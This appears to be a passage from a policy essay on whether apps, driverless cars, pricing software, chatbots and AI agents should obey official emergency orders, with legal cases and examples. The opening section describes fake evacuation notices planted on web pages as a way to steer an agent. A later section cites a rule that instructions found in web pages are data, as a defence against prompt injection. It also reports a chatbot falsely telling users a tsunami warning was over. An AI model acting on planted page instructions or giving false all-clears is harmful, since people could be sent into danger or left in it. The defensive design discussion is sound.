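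Keeping alerts separate from the web pages the agent reads is safer. A conventional program can collect alerts from the signed feed, check the signature, the sender's area and the expiry time, and pass the result to the agent through a channel that web pages can't write to. When the agent reads about an evacuation on a page, it can look for a matching alert in that channel. If there isn't one, it can tell the user what the page claims and where it found this, but it shouldn't cancel or buy anything because of the claim.

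This separation causes a problem when the trusted channel fails. In Beltrami County, official information had moved to a website and Facebook, which are the kinds of pages an agent shouldn't obey. But an agent that ignored them could have kept a real warning from its user. Showing the user the notice and its source avoids that mistake and lets the user decide whether to call the sheriff's office.

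The conventional program should limit which actions even a signed alert can trigger, because a CAP message includes free-text instructions, and someone with a stolen account can write anything there. It might let an evacuation order change a route or display a notice, but never authorise a payment or reveal a password. An attacker who got past the signature check could still send someone on a needless detour. The agent could still summarise the free text for the user.

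Driverless cars can't separate the channels as easily. They have to respond to cones, flares and handwritten signs, none of which carries a digital signature. During a real flood, a piece of plywood painted with "ROAD OUT" may be the only warning. The rule suggested earlier for a car's own sensors works here too. An unverified sign can make the car slow down or choose another road, but it can't cancel an official closure or send the car past a barrier. A prankster could still stop some cars with a fake sign, as they could with human drivers, but every car running the same software might be fooled by the same sign.

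## Who is liable for obeying and for ignoring

If a driver dies during a fire evacuation, the family may sue the company that made the driver's app, whether the app obeyed the evacuation order and the driver died on the detour or it ignored the order and the driver died in the fire. The amount a company expects to pay in each case will affect how it designs the app, even where no law requires the app to obey.

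Most of these claims would rest on negligence or product liability. To prove negligence, the injured person must show that the company owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and thereby caused the harm. Under strict product liability, the seller of a defective product must pay for the injuries the product causes, however careful the seller was. If the agency made the mistake, it may have government immunity, which prevents people from suing public bodies over many decisions.

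| What the system does | Example | Whom an injured person might sue | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys a right signal | The app avoids a closed highway and picks an unploughed forest road | The company, over the detour | The driver could see the snow |
| Obeys a wrong signal | The app follows a mistaken order and sends a driver towards a fire | The agency, the company or both | The agency may be immune, and the company will blame the agency |
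| Ignores a right signal | The app sends a driver onto a bridge that officials have closed | The company, and whoever left the bridge without barriers | The company may have owed the driver no duty |
| Ignores a wrong signal | The app keeps using an open road that an agency has marked as closed | Usually nobody | There is no injury |

A company that obeys a correct signal can still be at fault for what it does next. In the Sierra storm of 2021, Google Maps avoided the closed highways, but the mountain road it suggested instead was its own choice. Liability is harder to determine when a driverless taxi turns back at the edge of an evacuation zone. American law doesn't generally require people to rescue strangers, but a passenger might have a claim if they had stopped looking for other transport because the taxi had accepted their booking.

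Ignoring a wrong signal rarely leads to a lawsuit, though a regulator could still penalise a driverless-car company for it. The company learns that the signal was wrong only afterwards, so it can't count on that lower risk of a lawsuit when deciding whether to obey.

### A missing bridge in North Carolina

The best-known lawsuit over a navigation app's directions, Paxson v. Google, involves warnings from residents, not officials. On the rainy night of 30 September 2022, Philip Paxson was driving home through a neighbourhood he didn't know in Hickory, North Carolina. His family alleges that Google Maps directed him over Snow Creek on a bridge that had partly collapsed in 2013. His Jeep went off the edge and he drowned, as Schoenbaum (2023) reported for the Associated Press.

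There were no barriers to stop him. The State Highway Patrol attributed this to vandalism, according to Straight Arrow's *Family sues Google over man’s death after he followed Maps’ directions*. The patrol also said that no local or state body maintained the bridge and that the developer's company had dissolved, according to KSL's *Google sued for negligence after man drove off collapsed bridge*.

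The family alleges that a Hickory resident used Google Maps' "Suggest an edit" feature in September and November 2020 to report that the bridge had washed away. Google acknowledged the reports and marked them as in review, but allegedly did nothing more. MapQuest's app showed a gap in the road where Google's did not, according to the local television station WCNC. Google Maps apparently kept sending drivers over the bridge until two days after the family sued, according to an SFGATE article that Hiru News republished.

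Paxson's widow, Alicia, sued in Wake County Superior Court on 19 September 2023. Her lawyers' announcement, Saltz Mongeluzzi Bendesky's *Lawsuit filed against Google, Private Road Owners* (2023), lists Google and the road's alleged owners as defendants and gives the docket number as 23CV026335-910. Google expressed sympathy and said it was reviewing the lawsuit. More than three years later, nobody seems to have publicly reported a judgment or settlement, so the case sets no precedent.

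The case is hard to win under North Carolina law, because an injured person who was even slightly at fault recovers nothing in an ordinary negligence claim. That rule doesn't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct, which may be one reason the family also alleges both.

If a resident's report can make a company liable, a sheriff's closure presumably can too. But a claim based on what Google knew is easier to prove because Google gave people a way to report errors. A company with no such feature, or one that never subscribed to a county's closure feed, could more easily argue that it didn't know. The family partly answers that argument by also alleging that Google should have noticed from its traffic data that nobody had crossed the bridge since 2013. A court that accepted this would expect companies to use some independent judgement even when nobody has alerted them.

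### A police case in India

Three men died on 24 November 2024 when their car fell from an unfinished bridge into the Ramganga river near Bareilly, in northern India. They were on their way to a wedding. India Weekly reported that, according to police, Google Maps had led them onto the bridge, which had no warning signs.

The family in North Carolina sued for damages, but police in India opened a criminal case by filing a first information report, the document that starts an investigation, against four engineers from the state's Public Works Department. Deccan Herald's *PWD, Google Maps officials booked in Bareilly bridge death case* described an unnamed Google Maps official as a fifth suspect. India Weekly reported that the official was under investigation but that the police report didn't yet include a name. ETV Bharat's *Bareilly Bridge Accident* (2024) identified the official as Google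 Maps' regional manager and reported that, by Wednesday, Google had removed the route and the department had put barriers on the bridge.

A barrier would probably have saved the men whatever the app told them, as it would have saved Paxson. This is a good reason to investigate the engineers first. The threat of prison may get a company's attention faster than a claim for damages, but a regional manager may have no control over how staff elsewhere update the map. The manager might press the company to hide any road that looked doubtful, including some that people need.

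### Whether a map company owes a duty

In 2011 a Utah judge ruled that Google didn't owe a duty to Lauren Rosenberg, who was following its walking directions when a car hit her as she crossed a busy highway with no sidewalk. Judge Deno Himonas treated Google as a publisher, like the publisher of a guidebook, because anyone who entered the same two points would get the same directions. Warner Norcross + Judd's *Google Maps Shows the Path to Avoiding Liability for User Injuries* (2011) quotes another of his reasons, that Rosenberg was "on the scene where she could assess the safety risks".

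That reason is much weaker in an emergency, because a driver can look both ways before crossing a road but can't see a fire two ridges away. Paxson was also on the scene, but the road was unlit and it was raining. An empty driverless car has nobody inside to assess the danger. The ruling came from a trial court, so other judges don't have to follow it.

### The chart that followed the government

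*Brocklesby v. United States* shows that a company can be liable even when the mistake began with the government. The facts come from Judge Futey's later opinion in *Jeppesen Sanderson, Inc. v. United States*. On 8 September 1973, a World Airways cargo plane was descending towards Cold Bay, Alaska, in poor visibility. It levelled off at 3,500 feet and hit Mount Dutton, which is almost 5,000 feet high. All six people on board died.

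The crew had been using a chart made by Jeppesen, a private publisher. The FAA designs each airport's procedure for landing by instruments and publishes it as a table of courses and minimum altitudes. Jeppesen turns the table into a picture that pilots can read quickly. The victims' families and the airline argued that the Cold Bay procedure lacked a connecting segment that would have kept the plane at 8,000 feet until it joined the approach. The FAA's designer had drawn one, but a superior deleted it before publication.

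A jury awarded $11.63 million against Jeppesen in 1983, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the verdict in 1985. According to Spatial Law's *Spatial Products* (2008), the court held that Jeppesen could be strictly liable even though the defect was in the government's procedure, partly because the company had some ability to prevent the injury. Jeppesen paid about $12.8 million, which included interest and was reduced by the government's $5 million settlement with the plaintiffs.

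The case is an imperfect example of faithful copying. The jury heard claims of negligence, breach of warranty and strict liability, and gave one general verdict without choosing among them. Futey also thought the evidence pointed to Jeppesen's failure to print a separate government warning that a radio beacon was unreliable at low altitudes.

A navigation company that turns a county's file of closures into a route does something similar to Jeppesen. However, Jeppesen's charts were technical documents for pilots, and Lowering the Bar's *Judge Dismisses Google-Walking-Directions Case* (2011) distinguished the chart cases from general walking directions on that basis. Driverless cars seem closer to the charts, because a car relies on the closures it receives as a pilot in cloud relies on a chart.

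Jeppesen's staff manual included instructions to check the FAA's data for consistency, completeness and accuracy. The plaintiffs used those checks against the company at trial. A company that screens official orders for obvious mistakes could have its own procedures quoted in court if it misses one, while a rival that never checked would have no such record. Strict liability reduces this incentive not to check, since the rival would have to pay as well.

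### Suing the agency

Someone harmed by a wrong order may find it hard to sue the agency that issued it. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States for negligence but excludes "discretionary functions", meaning choices that involve policy judgement. The government relied on that exception in *Medley v. United States*, where the plaintiffs claimed a flight chart was dangerous. Many states protect their own officials similarly.

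Courts have been less forgiving when an agency chooses to inform people and gets the facts wrong. The case-law site Syfert quotes a 2006 decision that once the FAA chose to advise pilots about weather, it had to make sure the information was accurate. By the same reasoning, a county might be immune for choosing which zones to evacuate but not for losing the map outline its staff had drawn, as happened in the Kenneth Fire alert. State immunity laws differ, though, and some give extra protection during an emergency.

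### What Congress gave the phone companies

Congress took a very different approach from Brocklesby when it wanted mobile carriers to send emergency alerts. The Warning, Alert, and Response Network (WARN) Act of 2006 made participation voluntary. Under the U.S. Code's *Federal Communications Commission duties*, a carrier that transmits alerts and meets its obligations under the Act isn't liable to its subscribers or users for any harm that results from transmitting an alert or failing to transmit one.

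A carrier that relayed Hawaii's false missile alert was therefore very probably safe from its customers' lawsuits. The protection suits a company that only relays an alert and doesn't write it, choose its area or decide what anyone should do about it. The clause covers claims by subscribers and users, so it may not cover a pedestrian hit by a driver reacting to an alert. It protects carriers and their vendors and agents, but not everyone who builds software that reads alerts. A navigation company that changes a route because of an alert would need its own protection. Even companies that send alerts by satellite would need a new law, and H.R. 7022, in the version that the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) published in April, would protect them in nearly the same words.

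The Act also protects carriers that choose not to transmit alerts. That choice isn't "by itself" a basis for liability, though the carrier must tell its customers, including at the point of sale. This made sense for a voluntary programme, but a carrier faces little legal risk either way, so the liability protection removed a reason to refuse but didn't give carriers much reason to take part.

### Section 230 and a machine's own words

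Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided, as Morrison Foerster's *The Future of Section 230 Protection Against Product Liability Claims* (2024) explains. An app that displays a sheriff's order word for word has a good claim to this protection, because the sheriff wrote it. The claim is weaker if the app processes the order and picks a forest road, because the sheriff didn't choose that road.

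Recent rulings have made this distinction more important. In Lemmon v. Snap, parents whose teenage children had died in a car crash sued over Snapchat's speed filter, which displayed a user's speed. The Ninth Circuit ruled in 2021 that Section 230 didn't apply because the parents were suing over the filter's negligent design, according to Inside Privacy. Losing the Section 230 defence doesn't make a company liable, since the plaintiff must still prove the claim. Snapchat settled another speed-filter case, from Georgia, without admitting liability, just before a trial due to start on 2 November 2026 (Manins, 2026, *Snapchat settles lawsuit over the app's discontinued speed filter*).

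Davidson and Brito (2026) conclude in *Product Liability and Safety* that many courts have significantly narrowed Section 230 where a claim targets design. Both work for a firm that represents plaintiffs, but Sanchez (2026), writing in a Berkeley law journal, also argues that the section doesn't bar product liability claims. Some judges disagree. In December 2025, one dismissed a lawsuit over harmful videos on Google and TikTok, rejecting the argument that their automated reporting tools were defective, according to Shopifreaks' *Judge dismisses harmful content lawsuit against Google and TikTok* (2025). Google could raise a similar defense about the edits that Hickory residents suggested, but it would probably be weaker because the Paxson family objects to a route that Google produced rather than a video that a stranger posted.

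Even without Section 230, a plaintiff may have to persuade the court that an app is a product. One judge said applying product liability to social media was like fitting "a four-dimensional peg into a three-dimensional hole", but let the negligence claims continue, according to the law firm Benesch. Tech Policy Press' *From Dolls to Downloads* describes other courts asking whether each feature works more like a physical object or more like the expression of ideas. A calculated route seems closer to a physical object, since people use it to steer.

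A chatbot's summary of an evacuation order is harder to classify, because the sheriff supplied the facts and the model chose the words. In May 2025 a federal judge let a mother's lawsuit over her son's suicide proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI and Google. The judge declined at that early stage to hold that free-speech protections barred the suit (Claims Journal, *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide*, 2025). The parties later agreed to settle and the court dismissed the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*), so no appeals court will rule in it on who is responsible for a chatbot's words.

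For now, the safest course for an American company is to show the official text and do nothing else. That is adequate when a driver has time to read the text, but it is useless in a driverless car.

### The European rule

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, settles much of what American courts are still arguing about. Under the directive, software is a product, including AI systems and apps that companies supply free of charge, but information as such is not. However, the directive's introductory text gives the continuous supply of traffic data to a navigation system as an example of a service that counts as part of the product if the manufacturer controls it.

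An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but needn't prove that the company was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link when the claim is likely to be right but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A family in Paxson's position would depend less on showing that Google had read the residents' reports, and a company couldn't avoid liability simply by not knowing about the problem.

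The directive covers death, injury, and some damage to property and data. It doesn't cover lost time, so drivers delayed by Google's false reports of road closures in Germany in 2025 would have had no claim under it. The company therefore pays little when it sends drivers on needless detours.

If a defective app and a mistaken agency together cause an injury, the company can't reduce what it owes the victim by blaming the agency. But it has a defence if complying with legal requirements caused the defect. Suppose an app follows a mistaken road closure and sends a family towards a fire. The company may have to pay if it chose to follow closures. But if a law required every app to follow them and left no choice, the company might not have to, and the family would need to seek compensation from the agency under national law. A duty to obey could therefore shift the cost of official errors from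 companies to the people injured.

### What a legal shield would reward

Liability can distort the earlier threshold for obeying an order, *C* ÷ (*C* + *H*), because a company that cares only about its legal costs will replace the two harms with what it expects to pay. Suppose obeying a wrong order does 500 units of harm (*C*) and ignoring a right one does 1,000 (*H*):

| Legal rule | Pays for obeying a wrong order | Pays for ignoring a right one | Obeys if the order is at least this likely to be right |
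|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability both ways | 500 | 1,000 | 33% |
| Victims of ignored orders recover a tenth of their losses | 500 | 100 | 83% |
| Complete shield for obeying | 0 | 1,000 | 0% |

Under full liability, the company's threshold for obeying an order is the same as the public's. In the second row, the company would ignore an order that was 80% likely to be right. This could happen if courts followed Brocklesby when a company obeys and the Utah ruling when it doesn't. Under a complete shield, the company would obey any order, including one to evacuate ten million people.

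The best argument for a liability shield is that a company can't inspect a fire itself, and the public wants it to act before anyone can inspect it. If obeying a sheriff may cost millions, the company's lawyers will insist on checking every order first, even when the delay does more harm than an occasional mistake would. Full liability for both obeying and ignoring orders also might work less well in practice than it appears to in the table. The company pays for its mistakes but earns nothing from the people its warnings save, so it may drop the emergency features.

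However, shielding the company from liability may leave injured people with nobody to sue. If the agency is also immune, a family that followed a wrong order into a fire bears the whole loss. The agency and the company could each have caught the mistake, but neither would have a financial reason to look for it.

A narrower liability shield could keep most of the benefit. The U.S. Supreme Court set out a useful model in Boyle v. United Technologies (1988). A military contractor escapes liability for a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers that it knew about and the government didn't. The Court added the last condition because contractors would otherwise have a reason to keep quiet about risks.

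For emergency orders, such a shield would protect a company that authenticated the order, carried it out accurately and promptly told the agency about any error it noticed. It wouldn't protect a company that itself chose a forest road as the detour, or that followed an order whose area was obviously wrong. Unlike Jeppesen, a company that checked orders would then be legally safer for doing so.

The government could also agree to pay when its own mistake causes the harm. Before the trial, it agreed to cover the part of any judgment against Jeppesen that resulted from the FAA's procedure. The two sides were still in court over the size of that part in 1990, 17 years after the crash. A fixed compensation scheme would probably pay people injured by official orders sooner, and nobody would have to work out a jury's reasoning.

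None of this would apply to a company that never connects to official feeds. Legislators could make connecting a condition of selling navigation services, at least for large companies. Or they could borrow the WARN Act's notice requirement and make each app disclose which authorities' orders it receives, so that a driver in a county whose orders the app doesn't receive would know to check the sheriff's website before setting off.

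## Which signals should bind prices, feeds, chatbots and AI agents

An emergency declaration can give a pricing system a rule to apply, even though it doesn't specify which roads a navigation app should avoid. In California, a declaration legally limits what many sellers may charge, and a computer can apply that limit without any information about the fire. Feeds, chatbots and AI agents are harder cases because the orders that concern them are often less exact, and some restrict what people may read rather than where they may drive.

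### A price cap that a computer can apply

Section 396 of California's Penal Code makes it illegal to raise the price of many necessities by more than 10% after the president, the governor or a local authority declares an emergency. It covers food, medical supplies, fuel, building materials, hotel rooms and rental housing, among other things. The cap applies immediately and usually lasts 30 days, or 180 for repairs and cleanup, according to the California Attorney General's *FAQs on Price Gouging*. For most goods, the rule is simple:

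highest legal price = 1.1 × the price just before the declaration

Suppose a motel room cost $150 the day before an emergency declaration. Thousands of evacuees start searching for rooms, and the motel's pricing software calculates that it could now charge $260. A system that obeyed the declaration would show $165, and it could still lower the price if demand fell.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told companies during the Los Angeles fires of January 2025 that automated pricing did not excuse price gouging. "If that means departing from your algorithm, depart from your algorithm," he said, as quoted in Fortune's *LA wildfire evacuees face ‘obscene’ price gouging* (2025).

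Finding the earlier price can take some work. A shop that was running a sale may use its normal price, and a seller who didn't offer the item before may charge up to 50% above cost. For a home that nobody had rented or offered for rent in the past year, the limit is 160% of a federal estimate of fair market rent. An amendment that the governor signed in September 2026, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1365* (2026), adds a nightly limit of one-thirtieth of that limit for homes newly rented by the night. If the federal estimate were $2,500 a month, the owner could charge $4,000 a month or about $133 a night. A company can calculate all of these limits if it has kept its old prices.

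Where the price cap applies is less clear. The California Attorney General applies it even outside the declared area, wherever the emergency has increased demand. If a fire in San Diego County sends people to hotels in neighbouring Imperial County, those hotels have to follow the cap too. Software that checked only whether a hotel was in the declared county would miss them. However, the sudden rise in bookings that prompts the software to raise prices is also good evidence that the cap applies.

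A company also has to find the declarations. Cal OES's *Price Gouging*, a web page from the state's emergency office, lists the governor's declarations with the date each protection ends, but the company must ask the city or county about local ones. A single feed listing the places, goods and end date for each declaration would make automatic obedience much easier and would cost the state little compared with prosecuting people afterwards.

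Some price increases above the cap are legal, for instance when a supplier has charged the seller more. The seller has to prove this, and pricing software usually can't. It would make sense for the software to keep prices at or below the cap by default and allow an override only after an employee has entered the supplier's invoice as evidence.

The section may not cover the fare for a ride out of an evacuation zone, because it defines transportation services as moving or storing property, or renting equipment for it. But the attorney general treats the listed goods and services as examples, so someone could still argue that fares are covered.

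### What happened after the January 2025 fires

Governor Gavin Newsom declared an emergency on 7 January 2025. In February, the Los Angeles city attorney sued Blueground, which rents out furnished flats and sets its prices with software. The complaint suggested that the software may have contributed to illegal increases, according to The Real Deal (2025). The table uses one flat in North Hollywood to show how easily a program could have applied the cap on rent increases. The rents come from the complaint, as reported by Insurance Journal (2025), and the table assumes that the December listing was the right starting price.

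| Date | Monthly rent | Change | Under the $4,378 cap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December | $3,980 | – | Starting price |
| 10 January | $4,800 | +20.6% | No |
| 14 January | $4,340 | +9.0% | Yes |
| 23 January | $4,430 | +11.3% | No, by $52 |

Blueground denied breaking the law. It said that most of the listings were for future dates, many in the peak travel season, when the restrictions wouldn't apply. A program that compared a January price with a July one could find an increase that had nothing to do with the fires. In May 2026 the company settled for $1.2 million in penalties plus restitution to tenants, but the Los Angeles City Attorney's announcement, *City Attorney Hydee Feldstein Soto Recovers Full Restitution for Fire Survivors* (2026), doesn't resolve the dispute about dates.

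Airbnb argues that hosts set their own prices, while the city argues that Airbnb sets them when hosts turn on Smart Pricing, a tool that changes prices with demand. The city initially alleged that prices for at least 2,000 homes rose by more than 10% between 7 and 17 January 2025, before Airbnb disabled the tool in Los Angeles and Ventura counties, Stempel (2025) reported. It now alleges at least 2,600. The city's announcements don't separate increases made by the tool from those hosts made themselves. A judge let the case proceed in June 2026 but hasn't decided who is right, according to the Los Angeles City Attorney's *City Attorney Hydee Feldstein Soto’s Lawsuit Against Airbnb over Wildfire-Related Price Gouging* (2026).

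Airbnb then acted roughly as an obedient system would, showing an error message to hosts in the two counties who tried to set prices more than 10% above their old ones, according to Skift's *Airbnb Cracks Down on Price Gouging During L.A. Fires*. The company could evidently build the cap into its software during the emergency. If the cap had been ready on 7 January, it would have blocked most of the alleged increases, whoever set them.

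Punishing landlords afterwards has worked less well. The Rent Brigade, a tenants' group, found 18,360 possible rent increases above 10% in the year after the fires, The Real Deal (2026) reported. State and city prosecutors had charged 13 people in 10 cases, according to LAist's *After the fires, LA passed new laws against rent gouging*. Even if only a tenth of the increases were illegal, there would be more than 180 for each case. Prosecutors told LAist that an apparently illegal listing isn't enough, because they have to identify specific victims. A bill described by CalMatters would have made housing platforms remove a listing when police or prosecutors told them its price was illegal, but the governor vetoed it in October 2025 (Cal OES, 2025).

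Many economists dislike price caps because high prices attract more supply. A homeowner might rent out a spare room for $300 a night but not for $133. Although this is a serious objection to section 396, it does little to justify letting software break the law. Officials can also permit larger increases when they extend the cap.

Binding obedience therefore suits pricing software unusually well, because wrongly applying or ignoring a price cap does not send anyone into a fire. A seller loses some revenue for a few days if the software applies a cap by mistake, but a family that has just lost its home may be unable to afford another if the software ignores a valid cap.

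### Article 36 and the largest platforms

Article 36 of the Digital Services Act, the European Union's main law on online platforms, lets the European Commission order the largest platforms and search engines to respond to a crisis. Services count as the largest if about 10% of the EU's population use them each month (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). ChatGPT joined them as a search engine in August 2026 (European Commission, *Gesetz über digitale Dienste*, 2026). The extra duties start four months after the Commission notifies a company (legalblog.ie, *Large Platforms & Engines*), so they should apply to ChatGPT from around the end of the year.

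In the text published by the Council of the European Union, the procedure begins with a crisis, which the Act defines as extraordinary circumstances that lead to a serious threat to public security or public health in the EU or a significant part of it. A board of national regulators must recommend action before the Commission can require a company to assess whether its service contributes to the threat, take proportionate measures against that contribution, and report back. The order can last up to three months, and the Commission can extend it by up to three more on the board's recommendation.

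Article 36 requires the company to act but lets it choose the measures. Suppose floods hit several countries and false evacuation maps spread on a video app. The company might rank the maps lower in its feed, or put the civil protection agencies' posts at the top. If the Commission thinks this is ineffective, it can order the company to review its choice, but it can't dictate a particular measure. A program therefore has no specific instruction to execute.

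The procedure is also much too slow for an evacuation, because a fire can cross a town before a board of regulators has met. Most fires wouldn't qualify anyway, since they don't threaten a significant part of the EU. Article 48 is closer to what a person near a flood needs. It encourages platforms to join voluntary crisis protocols, which can include prominently displaying information from public authorities.

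The Commission must publish any decision it makes under Article 36, and it doesn't seem to have published one. In November 2025, the Commission was preparing a protocol for incidents and crises, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

The mechanism's critics worry more about censorship than about speed. Negotiators added it in March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine and the EU banned two Russian state broadcasters. The next month, 38 civil society organisations objected that the Commission could declare a crisis by itself and restrict information for years. The final version addressed part of this objection by adding the board and the time limit. DSA Observatory's *The DSA’s crisis approach* argues that the definition of a crisis is still too vague, since the Act's introductory text gives even "emerging conflicts" as an example.

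ISD's *Online Crisis Protocols* (2022) asked the Commission to clarify whether such a crisis counts as a "state of emergency" in human rights law, which would let governments suspend some rights. ISD also wanted civil society groups to have a fast way to report wrongful removals during a crisis. This seems sensible, because restoring a post three months later doesn't help people who needed it during a flood.

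### Police checks in France

Since November 2021, French authorities have been able to order a navigation app to hide its users' reports on named roads near a police check. The ban can last up to two hours for alcohol and drug tests, and up to 12 hours for more serious operations, such as a search for a kidnapper. It can cover roads up to 10 kilometres from the check in open country and up to 2 kilometres in a built-up area.

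A program can follow this order almost as easily as a price cap, because the order specifies the roads and the duration. The app has to hide every kind of user report on those roads, except safety reports on national roads, such as a crash or a car going the wrong way. It could therefore hide a report of a fallen tree on a small local road.

Letting users override the order would defeat it, since a kidnapper could override it too. The app also can't tell users much about what it is hiding. They therefore have to rely on limits that parliament set beforehand, and on someone reviewing afterwards whether the police respected them. Publishing how many orders were issued and how long they lasted would help with that review without revealing any current police check. If a fire broke out during a search, the app should keep showing evacuation zones and official closures. These come from the authorities,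 so an order to hide users' reports gives no reason to remove them.

### South Korea's martial law decree

On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law on television. A military decree that took effect at 11 p.m. banned political activity, including the National Assembly's, and put all media and publications under military control. Some lawmakers climbed a fence to get into the Assembly, and at about 1 a.m. the 190 who were present voted unanimously to end martial law. At about 4:30 a.m., Yoon announced that he would lift it. In April 2025 the Constitutional Court removed him from office for violating the constitution.

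South Korea's martial law decree would have passed every check described so far, because the sender was genuine, nobody had altered the message, and nobody had stolen the president's office's password. A news feed built to obey official emergency orders automatically might have hidden live video from outside the Assembly while lawmakers and protesters were using it to find out where to go. The constitution requires the president to lift martial law when a majority of the Assembly demands it, so hiding the video would have hindered the lawmakers who could end the emergency.

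The feed would also have needed to detect when the order ended. If it accepted signals only from the military command or the president, it would have kept applying the order for about three and a half hours after the Assembly's vote. The Assembly would not have sent a cancellation message in the usual format.

It would be difficult and risky to have an AI system judge whether an emergency order is lawful. The system might have to act while lawyers were still arguing about the order. If it could reject a decree as unconstitutional, it might also reject a valid evacuation order because a popular post had called it illegal. This approach would also let one company's model decide which orders millions of people saw.

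It is more practical to look at what the order asks for. If police order people out of a burning street, a few minutes' delay can kill someone. An order to suppress news is rarely as urgent, and obeying a wrong one can do enormous harm. Suppose wrongly obeying it does 1,000 units of harm and wrongly ignoring a valid one does 10. By the threshold rule, the system should obey only if the order is at least 99% likely to be right. In practice, people at the company should decide, with lawyers and, if possible, a court. The French rule is different because a statute limits it to a few roads for a few hours, whereas the Korean decree covered all media and had no end date.

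An illegitimate government can also give orders about roads. If soldiers had declared an avoidance area around the Assembly, driverless cars that followed the order would not have taken lawmakers to the vote. In the first two minutes, a company couldn't easily have distinguished that order from one issued for a gas leak. Lawmakers could still have walked or found a human driver, which is a good reason to keep some transport that doesn't depend on the same orders. The damage would also be limited if orders expired automatically, although that might not help before a vote two hours later.

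### What chatbots tell people

A chatbot can misreport an evacuation order, though it can't disobey one the way a car can. In July 2025 an earthquake off Russia's Kamchatka peninsula led to tsunami warnings around the Pacific. Grok, xAI's chatbot, reportedly told some users that Hawaii's warning was over when it was still in force. A false all-clear is especially dangerous because the user may stop looking for better information.

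One incident can't show how often chatbots get such questions wrong. A good test would put the same questions to several chatbots before an order, just after it, and just after officials lifted it. It would include addresses on both sides of a zone's boundary. It would also count false all-clears separately from needless warnings, because a chatbot that told everybody to leave would give no false all-clears but many needless warnings.

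Some developers have published relevant rules, but they cover emergencies or instructions in general. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models directs them to refer users to emergency services or give basic safety information when life is at risk. Companies that build products on Claude can't switch this off, so a hotel's booking assistant built on it should still help a guest who mentions a fire. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behavior, directs its models to treat instructions in web pages and tool results as information by default. This reduces the risk of prompt injection, but it also means that a genuine order on a sheriff's website has no special authority over the model.

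A chatbot should probably give the user the official order and say who issued it and when. It can also translate the order and explain whether an address is inside the boundary. If it finds no order, it should say that it found none, not that the area is safe. If the user describes flames next door, it should tell them to get out and call for help, whether or not anyone has issued an order.

### An agent with roads it may not use

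*Multilingual Agent System for Inclusive Wildfire Evacuation Guidance* (Kulkarni, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes BEACON, an AI agent for wildfire evacuations. The phone app plans a route to a shelter and answers questions in the user's language. The team, mostly at the University of San Francisco, notes that more than 80% of American phone alerts and local evacuation orders go out only in English, and that about 26 million residents have limited English.

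BEACON uses a separate routing program, not the language model, to choose the roads. It collects fire outlines and evacuation areas from Watch Duty, the fire-mapping app, and adds places where wind and dry conditions suggest danger. The routing program can't send a route through any of these areas. It looks for the shortest remaining route to a shelter, including any stops the user has requested. If a stop makes every route impossible, BEACON drops the stop and tells the user. If it finds no safe route, it tells the user to call 911.

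This division of work is sensible because a user may be able to talk a language model into suggesting a short cut, but can't make a routing program use a road it has removed. BEACON's own danger estimates can also add places to avoid without reopening areas that officials have ordered people to leave.

However, people under an evacuation order are already inside an area that no route may cross, and the paper doesn't explain how BEACON gets them out. Read literally, the rule would send all of them to 911, which could overload emergency lines as the false sirens did in Dallas.

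The model's list of active zones can also go out of date, because BEACON provides it when a conversation begins. If officials extend the evacuation to another street 20 minutes later, someone on that street may get the answer that there is no order unless the model has received an updated list.

The evaluation was small and qualitative, using data on nine Colorado fires from the summer of 2025 that each burned more than 1,000 acres. In a test with the outline of a fire near Montrose County, BEACON's routes consistently avoided the burning areas, while the commercial services used for comparison crossed places the team had asked them to exclude. The agent replied in the right language and followed users who switched languages. It also kept working when the team tested failures such as a missing route.

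These results show that the parts work together. Kulkarni and colleagues don't report how many routes they tested, the error rate, how accurate the translations were, or any trial with people in an evacuation drill. A mistranslated street name could make a perfect route useless, so accuracy would be the first thing to measure before a county recommended the app.

### Medicine for someone inside the zone

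Suppose a man asks an AI agent to get insulin to his mother, who lives alone in the hills and has one day's supply left. The agent can order from a pharmacy and book a courier. Half an hour ago, the sheriff ordered everyone on her street to leave.

If the agent obeys, it cancels the delivery, and the mother may be left without insulin or a way out. An agent using its own judgement might see clear roads on the map and send the courier. An agent that obeys by default but allows an override would refuse at first, and the son could insist. The son can accept a risk for himself, but the courier would be the one driving into the zone, so the courier has to know about the order and be free to refuse.

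The agent should also notice that the son may no longer want what he requested. Suppose the fire has a 30% chance of reaching the street today and, if it does, a 10% chance of killing someone still at home. The mother's risk if she stays is then 3%. Suppose a quick trip into or out of the zone carries a 0.2% risk for each person in the car.

| What the agent arranges | Risk to the mother | Risk to the driver | Total |
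|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin delivered, and she stays | 3% | 0.2% | 3.2% |
| A ride out, with insulin waiting at the shelter | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

The numbers are invented, but the comparison doesn't depend much on them. If somebody has to drive in, bringing her out is far better than leaving her with a parcel. The agent should tell the son about the order, give him the phone number for the county's evacuation help, and offer to have the insulin sent to a pharmacy near the shelter. None of this requires permission to break the order.

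The delivery may be worth the risk if she can't be moved, or if she has no insulin left and no ambulance can come for hours. Even then, the agent shouldn't hire a courier who doesn't know about the danger. It should help the son reach the emergency services, who can send a crew or escort a driver. If nobody answers, the agent can suggest asking a neighbour who is still there and may have a car, but the people involved have to decide.

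Sending a machine removes the risk to the driver but creates other risks. A drone could hit a firefighting plane, as one did over Los Angeles in January 2025. An empty driverless car could block the road, and in California an emergency geofencing message would direct it to stay out of the area, regardless of what the son wanted.

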